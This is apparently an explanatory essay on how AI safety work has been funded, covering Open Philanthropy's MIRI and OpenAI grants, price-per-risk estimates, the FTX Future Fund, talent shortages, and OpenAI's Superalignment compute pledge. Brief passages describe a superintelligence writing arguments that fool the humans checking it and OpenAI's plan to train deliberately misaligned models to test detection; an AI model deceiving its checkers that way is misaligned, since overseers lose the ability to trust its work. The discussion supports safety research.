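The reviewers thought the work was technically nontrivial and that one paper stood out, but they were unimpressed overall. They compared the total output to what a bright, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. At $100,000 a year, that research would be worth $100,000 to $300,000, while MIRI spent $1.65 million in 2015. The comparison is a little unfair because the five results were only a selection of MIRI's work. MIRI had also predicted that reviewers would be unimpressed without much more discussion than they had time for, whether or not the work was good. That may well be true, but it leaves an outside funder with no way to tell whether the work is good.

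The advisers also mostly doubted that solving MIRI's problems would be crucial. They agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI came within 20 years through deep learning, the method behind most of the recent progress in AI. The possibility that it would come that soon was Karnofsky's main reason for giving AI such a high priority.

Open Philanthropy still saw a case for giving MIRI anything from nothing to $1.5 million a year. The full $1.5 million would have closed much of MIRI's funding gap and paid for four to six more researchers, at $250,000 to $375,000 each. Soares had said that with a budget of $3–4 million a year and two years of reserves, he would stop spending time on fundraising, and that MIRI would put anything beyond that into prizes for open problems, up to $5 million.

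Open Philanthropy set its grant to MIRI at $500,000, an amount it chose to "most accurately signal our attitude toward MIRI". This was about what the better academic grantees could expect, though less than the very best could. Part of the grant acknowledged MIRI's early writing on how to give an AI the right values, and part compensated senior staff for their time on the review. Open Philanthropy was unsure of its verdict, and thought that few other funders would step in if MIRI's research was better than it looked. These are good reasons to make a grant, but none explains why it was $500,000 rather than $300,000 or $800,000. Open Philanthropy chose the amount partly as a message to other donors, who would read a large grant as an endorsement.

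A year later Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. The main reason was one very positive review of MIRI's work on "logical induction" by an outstanding machine learning researcher with an interest in safety. Logical induction is a way of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. The advisers remained sceptical on balance, but the review strengthened the claim that the research had a nontrivial chance of being extremely valuable, and a funder looking for rare, large successes can act on that chance. Open Philanthropy had also made several other AI grants by then, so a large one to MIRI would no longer look like a special endorsement.

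For the new grant, the funder adopted a new rule of covering about half of MIRI's annual budget. Under such a rule, the grantee's other donors help determine the size of the grant. The funder can match what they give, so if they double their gifts from $2 million to $4 million, its grant can double too. The rule protects the grantee from depending on one source and lets the funder rely on other people's judgement when it does not trust its own, but the size of the resulting grant is a poor guide to what the work is worth.

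From 2019 a committee set the amounts. Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* describes a small group of staff and trusted outside advisers who read each organisation's materials, discussed them, and then voted on how to divide a fixed budget between several grantees. Members could also vote to save some of the budget. Each grant was the average of their votes. For example, if five members voted to give an organisation $1 million, $2 million, $2 million, $3 million and $12 million, it would receive $4 million, although four of the five wanted less. Open Philanthropy wanted to leave room for individual judgement, and a majority vote would have ignored the member who wanted to give $12 million.

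Open Philanthropy explained the change by saying that it had found it hard to reach a size for each grant that it was satisfied with, and hard to understand its grantees well enough to hold them to account, given how much of their funding it provided. It also thought that individual donors sometimes overestimated how deep its investigations had been.

| Grant to MIRI | Amount | How Open Philanthropy set it |
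|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 for one year | Reviews of the research, then a figure that would signal moderate support |
| 2017 | $3,750,000 over three years | One very favourable review, and an aim of about half the budget |
| 2019 | $2,652,500 over two years, on top of the 2017 grant | Average of committee votes, with money added in November |
| 2020 | $7,703,750 over two years | Average of committee votes |

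When MIRI (2020) announced its 2020 grant from Open Philanthropy, it combined that grant with the second half of the 2019 grant to get a total of $4.38 million a year for two years, or roughly 60% of its predicted budgets. That annual amount is almost nine times the 2016 grant. Yet Open Philanthropy wrote of both the 2019 and 2020 grants that it saw the basic pros and cons much as before.

MIRI's growth explains most of the increase since 2017. If the 2020 figure of $4.38 million was 60% of MIRI's budget, the budget was about $7.3 million a year, compared with about $2 million in 2016. The earlier rule of giving half the budget would have produced $3.65 million, most of the 2020 figure, even if nobody's opinion of the research had improved. This explanation is partly circular, because an organisation's plans depend on how much it expects its largest funder to give.

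### Thirty million dollars and a board seat

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a much larger grant, giving OpenAI $30 million over three years (Open Philanthropy, 2017). Reviews of papers played little part in the decision. Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and, with one other member, oversee its work on safety and governance. The grant came to $10 million a year, nearly as much as the $10.5 million forecast for the entire AI safety field in 2017, though most of OpenAI's work at the time was ordinary AI research, not safety research.

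OpenAI had asked about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy made this proposal instead. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership. It thought that if transformative AI came early, OpenAI would probably have far more influence on the outcome than any group that worked only on reducing risk. It also doubted that anyone could plan well more than ten years ahead, and preferred to be close to a leading company and able to react rather than to back a particular line of research.

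Open Philanthropy was often reluctant to provide too large a share of an organisation's budget, but OpenAI had plenty of other income, so $10 million a year was acceptable. Such a limit is awkward for a funder trying to reduce the risks of advanced AI, because it allows many times more money to go to a rich company building advanced AI than to a small institute that works only on safety.

Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, calculated that Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI exceeded all its other AI safety grants combined. He suspected that the money mattered little to OpenAI and that the main benefit was a respected safety funder's public support. If he was right, Open Philanthropy was paying OpenAI for influence and also giving it an endorsement, which is odd for a funder that had limited MIRI's grant to $500,000 partly for fear of endorsing MIRI too strongly.

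Open Philanthropy also disclosed personal ties. Amodei and Christiano, two of its technical advisers, worked at OpenAI and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. None of this shows that the grant was a mistake, but it gave outsiders reason to want some check on the decision. Open Philanthropy planned an in-depth review after three years to assess whether OpenAI had become a force for reducing risk and whether the partnership was helping. Someone who later looked for a published version could not find one.

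### The last dollar

Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna supplied most of Open Philanthropy's money and wanted to give away their fortune within their lifetimes. As the grants grew, it became urgent to ask whether the money for a good grant should be saved for a better one later, since the fortune was fixed.

Ajeya Cotra, a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, explained its approach in a 2021 interview. In principle, every grant the funder could ever make would be ranked from best to worst, and the "last dollar" is the grant at which the money runs out. The funder should make a grant today if it is better than the last dollar and refuse it if it is worse, even if it would do some good.

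A funder with less money should set a lower maximum price for reducing risk. In an example with made-up prices, a funder with $10 billion can spend its first $2 billion reducing risk at $50 million per basis point, the next $3 billion at $200 million, and the last $5 billion at $1 billion. It should turn down a proposal that costs $3 billion per basis point, which would displace grants that reduce risk three times as much per dollar, but it should fund one that costs $400 million per basis point. If the funder had only $5 billion, it would spend its last dollar at $200 million per basis point, so it should turn down the proposal at $400 million per basis point.

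A funder has to decide how good a grant must be before it has seen most of the grants it could make. Open Philanthropy divided its giving between several "worldviews". One of them, longtermism, gives great weight to the people who might live in the far future, and so prioritizes reducing existential risk. Cotra and her colleagues were confident that the whole fortune could be spent under the other worldviews, for instance on improving the health of poor people. They were less sure about longtermism, and wanted to know whether they could spend everything under it without resorting to projects that felt like a Pascal's mugging.

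For this they needed an area that could use a large amount of money and whose cost-effectiveness they could estimate reasonably well. They chose biosecurity research and development that would speed up the response to any new pathogen. Cotra thought work on AI risk was then more cost-effective, but an estimate for AI would have been harder to trust, and the best AI grants might run out long before the money did. Since AI and biosecurity drew on the same longtermist budget, a cost-effectiveness estimate for one could set the minimum standard for grants in the other.

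The estimate was that billions of dollars would buy a small fraction of a "world saved". Dividing the cost by the fraction gives about $200 trillion per world saved. That is roughly twice the world's annual output, and nobody was proposing to spend it. A whole world is 10,000 basis points, so:

$200 trillion ÷ 10,000 = $20 billion per basis point

Cotra considered this estimate conservative, a lower bound on what the last dollar could achieve and therefore an upper bound on the price of reducing risk. Such a bound can justify rejecting a grant but not approving one. If the funder can always buy risk reduction at $20 billion per basis point, it should refuse anything more expensive. It cannot conclude that a grant at $15 billion per basis point is worth making, because its last dollar may actually buy risk reduction at $1 billion per basis point. To approve a grant, the funder needs an estimate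 of the most its last dollar could achieve.

### What a basis point was worth

In November 2021 a member of the Effective Altruism Forum asked how much the movement should be willing to pay for a 0.01% reduction in existential risk. Cotra's number confused him because it was so far from his own estimates and from what Open Philanthropy seemed willing to pay in practice.

He was comfortable paying $100 million per basis point, provided the estimate of the reduction was robust, and leaned towards accepting $300 million if the grant could not wait. At $1 billion, he was weakly against funding the work immediately, though he would pay for research and early development in case more money arrived. He would not fund it at well above $10 billion. Other people used a variety of methods, and their answers clustered around $1 billion. The median of a later collection of such thresholds is about $460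 million.

The next table converts these into a price per life. It counts only the 8 billion people now alive, so one basis point equals 800,000 expected lives.

| Price per basis point | Where it comes from | Price per life |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | The questioner's comfortable level | $125 |
| $300 million | The questioner, for urgent grants | $375 |
| $460 million | Median of a later collection | $575 |
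| $1 billion | Where many answers clustered | $1,250 |
| $20 billion | Cotra's conservative estimate | $25,000 |

Cotra's figure is 20 to 200 times what most people in the discussion had in mind, and more than 200,000 times the $87,500 per basis point that Salamon's 2009 talk implied. Both estimates could be right, because Salamon was guessing what a dollar achieved when hardly anyone was funding the work, while Cotra was describing the least cost-effective grant a very rich funder might still have to make.

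The last column shows why the choice of bar matters. At $1 billion per basis point, reducing existential risk is cheaper per life saved than the best health charities, even counting only people alive today. At $20 billion, it costs about five times as much per life saved as distributing malaria bed nets, according to one participant's rough calculation. A funder paying that price is doing so mostly for future generations, and has to believe that their existence matters a great deal.

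Researchers can also use the bar to judge which risks deserve attention. The philosopher Toby Ord had put the risk from asteroids this century at about one in a million, or a hundredth of a basis point. At $100 million per basis point, removing that risk would be worth $1 million, less than most space projects cost. Ord's estimate for AI was one in ten, or 1,000 basis points, worth $100 billion at the same rate. But that was about twice what the whole movement was thought to have, and a funder could not buy all 1,000 basis points at that rate, because the cheapest would be bought first and the rest would cost more.

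The questioner based his figure on one project, which he would not name, that had gone from unfundable to fundable within a few years without much new evidence about it. He worked out the implied price, then adjusted it for his own likely bias and for how much money he expected to come in. A friend of his instead divided all the money in the movement by the remaining risk. With about $50 billion and Ord's estimate of one in six for all existential risks, the average comes to $30 million per basis point. The friend then raised the price to allow for the next purchase being worse than the average one.

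The friend's method assumes that money can remove the whole risk and that the whole fortune is enough to do it. If money can remove only a tenth of the risk, the average price is $300 million. Nobody in the discussion had good evidence about how much of the risk money could remove. In September 2022 the questioner warned that his numbers were off-the-cuff and that he now saw more reasons to raise them than to lower them. He worried that organisations would base large decisions on them anyway.

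### The FTX Future Fund

Several of these prices were based on the expectation that the movement would soon become much richer. Much of the $50 billion was the paper wealth of Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. In February 2022 he and his colleagues launched the FTX Future Fund under Nick Beckstead, who had led Open Philanthropy's first investigation of MIRI. The fund planned to spend at least $100 million that year and possibly up to $1 billion.

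The fund made grants much faster than Open Philanthropy had. By the end of June it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, and by September it had committed about $160 million. The June total was twenty times the narrow count of spending across the whole AI safety field in 2016, although the fund also paid for work on pandemics and much else. Besides taking applications, it gave budgets to more than a hundred people outside its staff and let them recommend grants. This avoided the shortage of staff time that had limited Karnofsky in 2016, but each grant received less scrutiny.

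When a second funder on this scale pays for the best projects, the first has to spend its money on less cost-effective ones, so both can justify paying more for the same benefit. In Cotton-Barratt's 2014 model, doubling the total that will eventually be spent doubles the cost of the last unit of benefit.

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. The Future Fund's staff had resigned the day before the filing, warning that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its commitments. Some grantees had hired people expecting money that never came. Others had received their grants but had to worry that the bankrupt company's creditors would ask for the money back.

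Open Philanthropy had also lost money during 2022, as shares in Facebook's parent company fell. By November it could expect requests from the projects that FTX had been supporting, and it paused most new longtermist commitments while it worked out a new bar for funding. It raised the bar when it lifted the pause in January 2023. Some projects that would have qualified a year earlier no longer did, although their research was no worse and the risk from AI was no smaller.

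## Whether more money would help: the arguments from people and from time

While Open Philanthropy and the FTX Future Fund were working out how to give away billions, many people in the field doubted that a lack of money was limiting progress on alignment. Ben Pace had already told WikipediaEA in 2019 that progress depended on getting good people to do conceptual work.

Their argument rests on three premises: progress depends on a few very able researchers and on experienced people to supervise newcomers, both groups are tiny, and money cannot enlarge them much before powerful AI arrives. If all three are true, a funder who doubles the budget will either pay the same people more or hire people who contribute little.

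The argument from time is that if the research has to be done in a strict sequence, a larger budget cannot make up for a lack of years, even if good researchers are plentiful. A funder worried about a shortage of people can at least pay for recruiting and training, but one who thinks the work takes too long has to find a way to delay the AI.

### What a good hire was worth

The usual evidence for a shortage of people came from surveys by 80,000 Hours. *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017) asked leaders of effective altruist organisations how much money would make up for losing a typical recent hire for three years, if nobody else could employ that person either. *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018) asked nearly the same question. The ranges below run from the 10th to the 90th percentile.

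| | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Senior hire, median | $1 million | $3 million |
| Senior hire, range | $500,000 to $19 million | $380,000 to $20 million |
| Junior hire, median | $250,000 | $450,000 |
| Junior hire, range | $30,000 to $1 million | $60,000 to $3.2 million |

Many of these organisations worked on causes unrelated to alignment, such as animal welfare or global poverty, and only one of the 37 respondents in 2018 came from MIRI. But that year 80,000 Hours also asked what Open Philanthropy should pay to immediately add one person able to get a technical safety research job at OpenAI, DeepMind or MIRI. The median of 18 answers was $2.5 million, five times Open Philanthropy's first grant to MIRI.

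The leaders still thought that more money would help. In 2017 they estimated that doubling their funding would let them do 28% more good, and that doubling their pool of good applicants would let them do 49% more (both averages give larger organisations more weight). 80,000 Hours also asked people at the same event how much more good a well-informed donor could do with $1 billion than with $100 million. The median guess was 4.5 times as much, which makes the average dollar of the $1 billion a little less than half as useful as the average dollar of the $100 million.

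80,000 Hours had little confidence in its own figures. In *Why do some organisations say their recent hires are worth so much?*, it explained that most people had answered after a couple of minutes' thought, and that it is easier to picture losing a colleague than to picture everything a large donation could do. Some organisations could also raise money whenever they wanted it. Such an organisation would hardly miss the $1 million it gave up to keep somebody, so its answer mostly shows how easily it raises funds.

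Supervision makes the figures even harder to interpret. 80,000 Hours gave an example with made-up numbers, in which each new employee takes up $100,000 worth of a manager's time a year. A candidate who produces $150,000 worth of work then adds $50,000, one who produces $110,000 adds $10,000, and one who produces $100,000 adds nothing. The best candidate is only 36% more productive than the runner-up but five times as valuable. If the organisation trained more managers and halved the cost of supervision, the three candidates would add $100,000, $60,000 and $50,000, and all would be worth hiring. The apparent shortage of good candidates was partly a shortage of managers, which money can relieve, though not quickly.

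Leaders of these organisations gave several reasons for not just offering higher salaries. One told 80,000 Hours that qualified people "just don't really exist". Others worried about being unfair to existing staff. One guessed that raising salaries by 50% might increase hiring by about 10% and would raise total costs by about 30%, since everybody would need the rise.

On this guess, an organisation that spends $3 million a year and is about to hire ten people would pay roughly $900,000 a year for one extra person, or $2.7 million over three years. That is slightly less than the 2018 median for a senior hire and six times the median for a junior one. So an organisation that believed its own survey answers should have raised pay to attract a research director but not an assistant.

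Plenty of people wanted these jobs. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, surveyed the wider movement in 2019 and found that 23% of respondents named the difficulty of getting a job in effective altruism as a barrier to becoming more involved. It also counted 462 people, or 38%, with at least three years of work or graduate experience in the skills that leaders most wanted. Many of them would probably not have made good alignment researchers. But employers who turn away experienced applicants lack either exceptional talent or the time to train and assess ordinary talent, and the surveys don't show which.

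### Paying for research that nobody can grade

In September 2021 Yudkowsky answered questions from a group of mostly anonymous invitees about what anyone could still do to make AI go well. MIRI published the transcript that November as *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*. He thought almost everyone in the field avoided the hard problems because people prefer projects they know will succeed and lead to a paper, so more money "just produces more low-quality work". He considered Paul Christiano's ideas wrong, but valued him as one of the few people trying to have foundational ideas at all, and said that with "another 10 of him" something might go right. At the 2018 median of $2.5 million each, ten more researchers would be worth $25 million. Open Philanthropy could easily have paid that, but nobody knew where to find them.

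Yudkowsky (2022) went further in *AGI Ruin*, writing that the field could not recognise real progress and that a billion dollars would produce mostly noise, drowning out what little progress others were making. On this view, extra money does harm. Suppose a field publishes 100 papers a year, 20 of them good, and new funding adds 900 papers, 10 of them good. The number of good papers rises from 20 to 30, but a newcomer who cannot tell good papers from bad will find about one good paper in every 33 they read, instead of one in every five.

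This claim is hard to assess because the people who would have to confirm it disagree about which research is good. In 2016, Open Philanthropy's reviewers were unimpressed by MIRI's own results. In the 2021 discussion, one participant thought Yudkowsky undervalued small problems, since people solve big problems by solving many small ones. Yudkowsky replied that they probably disagreed about how hard alignment was and how much time was left to solve it, and that he did not doubt what small advances could achieve over decades. His low opinion of the field's work therefore depended partly on how little time he thought was left.

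Even Yudkowsky wanted some things that money helps to buy. He wanted to try some ideas in machine learning with a handful of trustworthy people who would not publish the results. A participant thought that finding five such people was feasible and that money could pay for the computing, but Yudkowsky did not know how to set this up.

### Five million dollars for a mathematician

If the field is short of exceptional minds, a rich funder might try to hire some. People had suggested this online since at least 2014, often half-jokingly and with the mathematician Terence Tao in mind. The most detailed version, *Recruit the World's best for AGI Alignment*, proposed offering about $5 million for a year's work to people such as Tao or the champion programmer Gennady Korotkevich, and perhaps to anyone with a Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics. As an alternative, it suggested that a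 panel of leading safety researchers could name the people it most wanted, with contracts as short as three months and pay as high as $1 billion.

These sums are large compared with what the field was used to. Open Philanthropy's two-year grant to MIRI in 2020 would have paid for one such mathematician for about eighteen months. But the sums are small compared with the prices funders were discussing for a reduction in risk. At $100 million per basis point, which the questioner on the Effective Altruism Forum was comfortable with in 2021, $5 million is well spent if it lowers the risk by five in a million. If the risk from AI is one in ten, the mathematician would need a one in 20,000 chance of eliminating it. A billion-dollar contract would need a one in a hundred chance. Karnofsky's old complaint applies here, since nobody can tell a one in 20,000 chance from a one in two million chance.

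In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argued against funding mathematicians and champion programmers to work on alignment. He argued that they quickly find out whether they are right in their own fields, and might not do equally great work in a field where nobody can tell them. They probably would not know where the real difficulties lay, and their funders would not be able to judge the results unless he evaluated everything himself, which he did not have the stamina to do. He conceded that a very talented person still in their twenties, who was interested and had done the reading, had a better chance of contributing than a random person.

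A more practical objection was that mathematicians at that level may refuse to work on a problem that does not interest them, although some very good ones do leave universities for hedge funds. Another was that alignment offered few questions precise enough to hand over. This is more serious, because Yudkowsky himself estimated in 2013 that stating a problem precisely could be half the work.

*Convincing All Capability Researchers* proposes paying $1 million each to people who make AI more capable. Such a scheme would also need people to specify the problem, choose whom to pay, keep up with the researchers and review their work. The proposal acknowledges that it might backfire by intensifying the race to build AI.

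Yudkowsky had slightly more hope for promising to pay a lot of money to anyone who produced good work, once they had produced it, and separately paying people in advance if they seemed likely to produce it. A funder who pays afterwards still needs someone to judge the work, but that person can wait until its value is clearer.

### Early work and late work

Ord (2014), in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, asked when an hour of work does the most good. His main reason for waiting was "nearsightedness", the difficulty of understanding a threat that is still far off. Someone who spends a decade on the safety of self-improving AI may learn later that the danger came from something else, or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done immediately was worth less than a tenth of the same research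 done later.

Other kinds of work are better done early. A movement heading in the wrong direction gains more the sooner it changes course, and a person who acquires a skill early has longer to use it. Recruiting gains the most from an early start, and Ord thought an early hour spent building a movement could well produce a hundred hours of work later. He therefore recommended spending the next decade mostly on direction, skills and growth, and doing more research on specific risks afterwards.

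The median answer from leaders in the 2018 survey was also that one good hire now was worth two of the same ability in two years' time, which implies a discount rate of 41% a year. 80,000 Hours warned against relying on this figure, partly because some respondents had no use for a second person with the same skills.

The claim that money cannot hurry alignment depends on what Ord called "serial depth", the number of stages that must be done one after another, like the storeys of a skyscraper. He was least certain about this consideration. He cited *The Mythical Man-Month*, the book Eugene Leitl had brought up with Yudkowsky in 1998, but the business examples he knew of involved a couple of years at most. Deep theoretical research may take far longer, and he had no figure for it.

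Ord also assumed there was plenty of time. The surveys he used gave even odds of roughly human-level AI by 2040 or 2050, then 25 to 35 years away. If only five years were left, the same considerations would lead to nearly the opposite advice. Researchers could already study systems similar to the dangerous ones, so they would be less likely to work on the wrong thing. New recruits would have little time to make up for the effort spent training them. And two years of work that had to be done in sequence, a minor delay in a thirty-year plan, would use up almost half of the remaining time.

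Ord later argued in *Broad Timelines* that nobody has enough evidence to be sure when AI will transform the world, and that people should plan a portfolio of work that accounts for this uncertainty. A funder who follows this advice would pay for some research that can finish soon and some recruiting that helps only if AI comes late.

### A halt or a slowdown

In 2021 Yudkowsky doubted that delay was worth much either. When a participant suggested stirring up public fear of AI research, he asked what the point of three months or two years of delay would be "if we all die at the end". He also feared that governments would respond by racing to build their own AI.

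He was more interested in quieter ways of buying time. AI researchers earn status and higher salaries by publishing results, and each publication brings AGI a little closer. He wanted DeepMind and other companies to give the same salaries and promotions to researchers who kept their discoveries to themselves. This would use money to delay AGI, though he did not estimate the cost.

A much longer delay fits Yudkowsky's view better. In *AGI Ruin*, he described alignment as deadly because people would have to succeed soon, and on the first critical try. He did not claim that it was impossible for scientists with a hundred years and unlimited retries. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Soares argued for a halt instead of a larger research budget, and MIRI changed its work accordingly. A halt could last as long as the research needed, so it avoids Yudkowsky's objection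 to a two-year delay.

Dario Amodei, who had argued with Yudkowsky at the 2013 meeting and now ran Anthropic, asked for much less. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, he called for a slowdown that would gain "an extra year or two".

To compare extra time with extra money, suppose that 1,000 researchers cost $250,000 each a year and that dangerous AI is four years away. They will do 4,000 researcher-years of work for $1 billion. A two-year delay raises that to 6,000 researcher-years for another $500 million. A funder could get the same 6,000 at the same extra cost by hiring 500 more people at the start. If only the amount of work matters, the two plans are equally good. But if the solution takes five consecutive stages of a year each, the larger team will fail because it has only four years, while the smaller team may succeed with the delay. The delay is also better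 if the extra 500 people are much less able than the first 1,000.

However, a delay has drawbacks beyond the salaries. Companies lose revenue, everyone waits longer for the benefits of AI, and a rival who refuses to slow down may develop advanced AI first. In 2021 Yudkowsky expected the next competitor to be between three months and two years behind, so a leading company that stopped alone could gain no more time than that. The extra years may also be less productive than the ones before them. Karnofsky had expected better AI tools to make the research easier, and researchers would lose some of that help if a pause stopped the tools from improving.

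### Turning money into research

People do respond to money. The Future of Life Institute received almost 300 proposals in 2015. In the 2017 survey, one leader thought the bottleneck was learning to trust and train people, not a lack of people who could eventually do the work. Another wanted more training programmes "with proper salaries". If they were right, the shortage is temporary, and a funder can shorten it by paying trainees and their teachers.

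A large number of applicants is weak evidence that more money would help, since Yudkowsky never denied that money attracts people who write papers. A better test would compare trainees who only just won a place with applicants who only just missed one, and check several years later which group had done more useful research. To test whether higher pay attracts better researchers, an employer could advertise similar posts at different salaries and have assessors grade the applicants without knowing which salary each had seen. Paying mathematicians to do the research would also be easy to test. A funder could hire ten for a year, mix their work with that of existing researchers, remove the names and ask judges from rival schools of thought to grade it. If the judges could not agree on which work was good, that would support Yudkowsky's complaint about the field and be a reason to fix the grading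 before paying for more research.

Automated research may ease the shortage of people who can do alignment work, because funders could buy computing to run AI systems that do it. People who can check the work would then be scarce. One participant in the 2021 discussion hoped that humans with AI assistance could check an AI's arguments without having to produce them. Yudkowsky replied that a superintelligence could write arguments that fooled its readers, so they would need a reason to trust it before reading them. His objection is much weaker against systems no cleverer than the people checking them, and such systems might still do a great deal of useful research.

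Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher who took part under his own name, wanted to rely on mathematical proof. Proofs can be checked quickly, and he mentioned a 500-line program that rapidly verifies a library of 38,000 theorems. If people could state safety as a theorem, they could spend money on having machines search for proofs and would not need to trust the machines. Yudkowsky did not see what the theorem would be. Researchers can prove things about the arithmetic inside a neural network, but he saw no way to get from there to what the system is trying to do. If he is right, more money could produce more proofs, but researchers would still face the difficult part, which is working out what to prove.

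Researchers could best test the argument from time by recording, for particular problems, when each important result appeared, which earlier results it depended on, and how many people were working on the problem. If the gaps between dependent results shrank as the field grew, extra people were speeding up the work, and a bigger budget could replace some of the years still needed. The case for seeking more time would be much stronger if the gaps stayed the same while spending rose tenfold.

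## Safety budgets as a share of AI spending, 2023 to 2026

In *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023), OpenAI announced a team to build an artificial alignment researcher and so get around the shortage of human ones. It promised computing power, or "compute", instead of a sum of money. OpenAI would devote 20% of the compute it had already secured to the problem over the next four years.

Earlier budgets, such as Goertzel's and MIRI's, were built around a team, but OpenAI set aside a share of its own resources. Experiments on large AI models need the same scarce chips as product development, so a safety team inside an AI company needs a share of those chips as much as it needs money for salaries. Setting the budget as a fraction also suits competitors. A safety budget of $1 billion might be trivial for one company and ruinous for another, but if they all give up the same share of their research,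 none loses much ground to the others.

### A fifth of which compute

OpenAI wanted to solve "the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment" by mid-2027. It expected training on human feedback to fail once AI systems were much smarter than the people judging them. It planned to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, then use vast amounts of compute to have it work on aligning its more capable successors.

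The first automated researcher would have to be aligned. OpenAI planned to train it on tasks that people find hard to grade, with other AI systems helping to grade them. OpenAI would then search automatically for bad behaviour and signs of trouble inside the model. Finally, it would deliberately train some misaligned models to see whether its methods caught them.

If the plan worked, OpenAI could get more automated researchers by adding chips, though a small human team would still have to get the first one right. OpenAI also required that a solution come with evidence and arguments that convinced the machine learning and safety communities. That standard is demanding because experts in the field disagree widely about which research is worth doing.

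OpenAI's 20% pledge applied only to compute it had secured by July 2023, so later purchases would not add to it. Suppose, for illustration, that the company had secured 10,000 chips for four years, which would make the pledge 2,000 chips. If it had 100,000 chips by 2027, it could keep the pledge with 2% of them.

The compute was also meant for teams other than the new one. OpenAI called the new team its "chief basic research bet" but expected many others to contribute. It described work on the safety of existing products such as ChatGPT, and on misuse, bias and disinformation, as separate from the new effort.

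### What the team received

The team lasted less than a year. Its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. Leike wrote that he and his colleagues had sometimes been "struggling for compute", and that safety had taken second place to "shiny products".

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work who said the team never got close to 20%. It received a much smaller allocation, which the company reassessed every quarter, and managers routinely turned down its requests for more. Five of the sources thought the problem worsened after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. Another said it had existed from the start. The team published experiments on using a weaker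 AI model to control a stronger one, but one source said the lack of compute had held back its more ambitious ideas.

One of the sources also said nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. It might have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1 or 2% for three years and most of the total in the fourth. If OpenAI had 10,000 chips, the team would get 2,000 throughout under the first reading and 500 under the second. Under the third, OpenAI could give the team only 100 or 200 until the summer of 2026 without breaking its promise.

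The sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not answer Kahn's request for comment. But their account is consistent with Leike's public complaint. It is also consistent with a later report in *The New Yorker*, which Tech Brew says found that the team had received only about 1 to 2% of OpenAI's compute, on its oldest hardware. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had also resigned from OpenAI, estimated in Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) that nearly half the staff working on the long-term risks of AGI had left by that August.

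Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, first replied by thanking Leike and describing a different approach, which would put much more emphasis on testing models under development than on theories of how to make future ones safe. Five senators then wrote to Altman and asked, among other things, whether OpenAI would honour its commitment to dedicate "20 percent of its computing resources to research on AI safety" (Office of Senator Schatz, 2024). The commitment the senators described was broader than the one OpenAI had made. The company answered that it would honour the commitment, over multiple years (BNN Bloomberg, 2024).

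Altman restated the commitment the next day as at least 20% of computing resources for "safety efforts across the entire company", in a post that Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access* reproduces. In 2023 the compute was for aligning superintelligence, and work on the safety of current products was additional. By August 2024 the same 20% could include both, which made the promise much easier to keep. Altman did not say how much compute the original effort had received.

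### The case for a third

A few months after OpenAI's announcement, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other prominent researchers called for a larger commitment from more organizations. Their paper, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, urged large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. They posted a first version in October 2023, and *Science* published the paper in May 2024.

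The paper's argument for spending more is fairly strong. Companies were racing to build systems that act on their own, and nobody knew how to make them reliably pursue the goals their makers intended. Learning how would take research, which might last years. Yet by the paper's estimate, only 1 to 3% of AI publications were about safety.

The paper's only argument for one third is that safety funding should be comparable to funding for capabilities, meaning what AI systems can do. One third of the budget is half as much as the other two thirds, so "comparable" is a fair description, but it would describe a quarter or a half about as well. The number is therefore better understood as a statement of priorities than as an estimate of cost.

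Reuters reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had spent $6.7 billion on research and development in the first half of that year. A third of that for safety would have been $2.2 billion in six months, more than 200 times the forecast for the whole AI safety field in 2017. Employing a thousand safety researchers at an illustrative $500,000 a year each would have used only $250 million of it over those six months. OpenAI would have had to spend nearly all the rest on compute, or on many more people than the field had.

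The calculation needs a research budget, and the much larger sums in the news are mostly for other things. Anthropic has signed agreements worth up to $807 billion over the coming decade for computing power, chips and data centres, according to a New York Times tally cited in The Indian Express's *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). A third of that is $269 billion, but the proposal doesn't apply to the whole sum, because some of the agreements are conditional and Anthropic will use much of the capacity to serve customers.

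### When a fraction is enough

One can work out what would have to be true for a given share to be enough. Let *A* be the amount that alignment research will cost and *C* the amount that companies will spend on the rest of AI research before they build a dangerous system. The share of research that has to go to safety is then:

share = A ÷ (A + C)

If *C* is $300 billion, a made-up figure, each rule supplies the following amount by the time it matters.

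| Share of AI research spent on safety | Total spent on safety |
|---|---|
| 6% | $19 billion |
| 20% | $75 billion |
| One third | $150 billion |

A third is therefore enough if alignment costs no more than half as much as all other AI research. If alignment costs $10 billion, 3% would be enough. If it costs $1 trillion, companies would have to spend 77% of their research budgets on safety. Nobody knows which cost is closer to the truth, so anyone choosing a fraction still has to guess how hard alignment is and how much it would cost relative to other AI research.

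One advantage of the ratio is that, if AI progress depends mainly on spending, a boom that brings dangerous AI closer also brings the safety money sooner. The total in the table is the same whether companies spend the $300 billion over three years or ten, whereas a fixed annual budget would provide less in total over three years than over ten.

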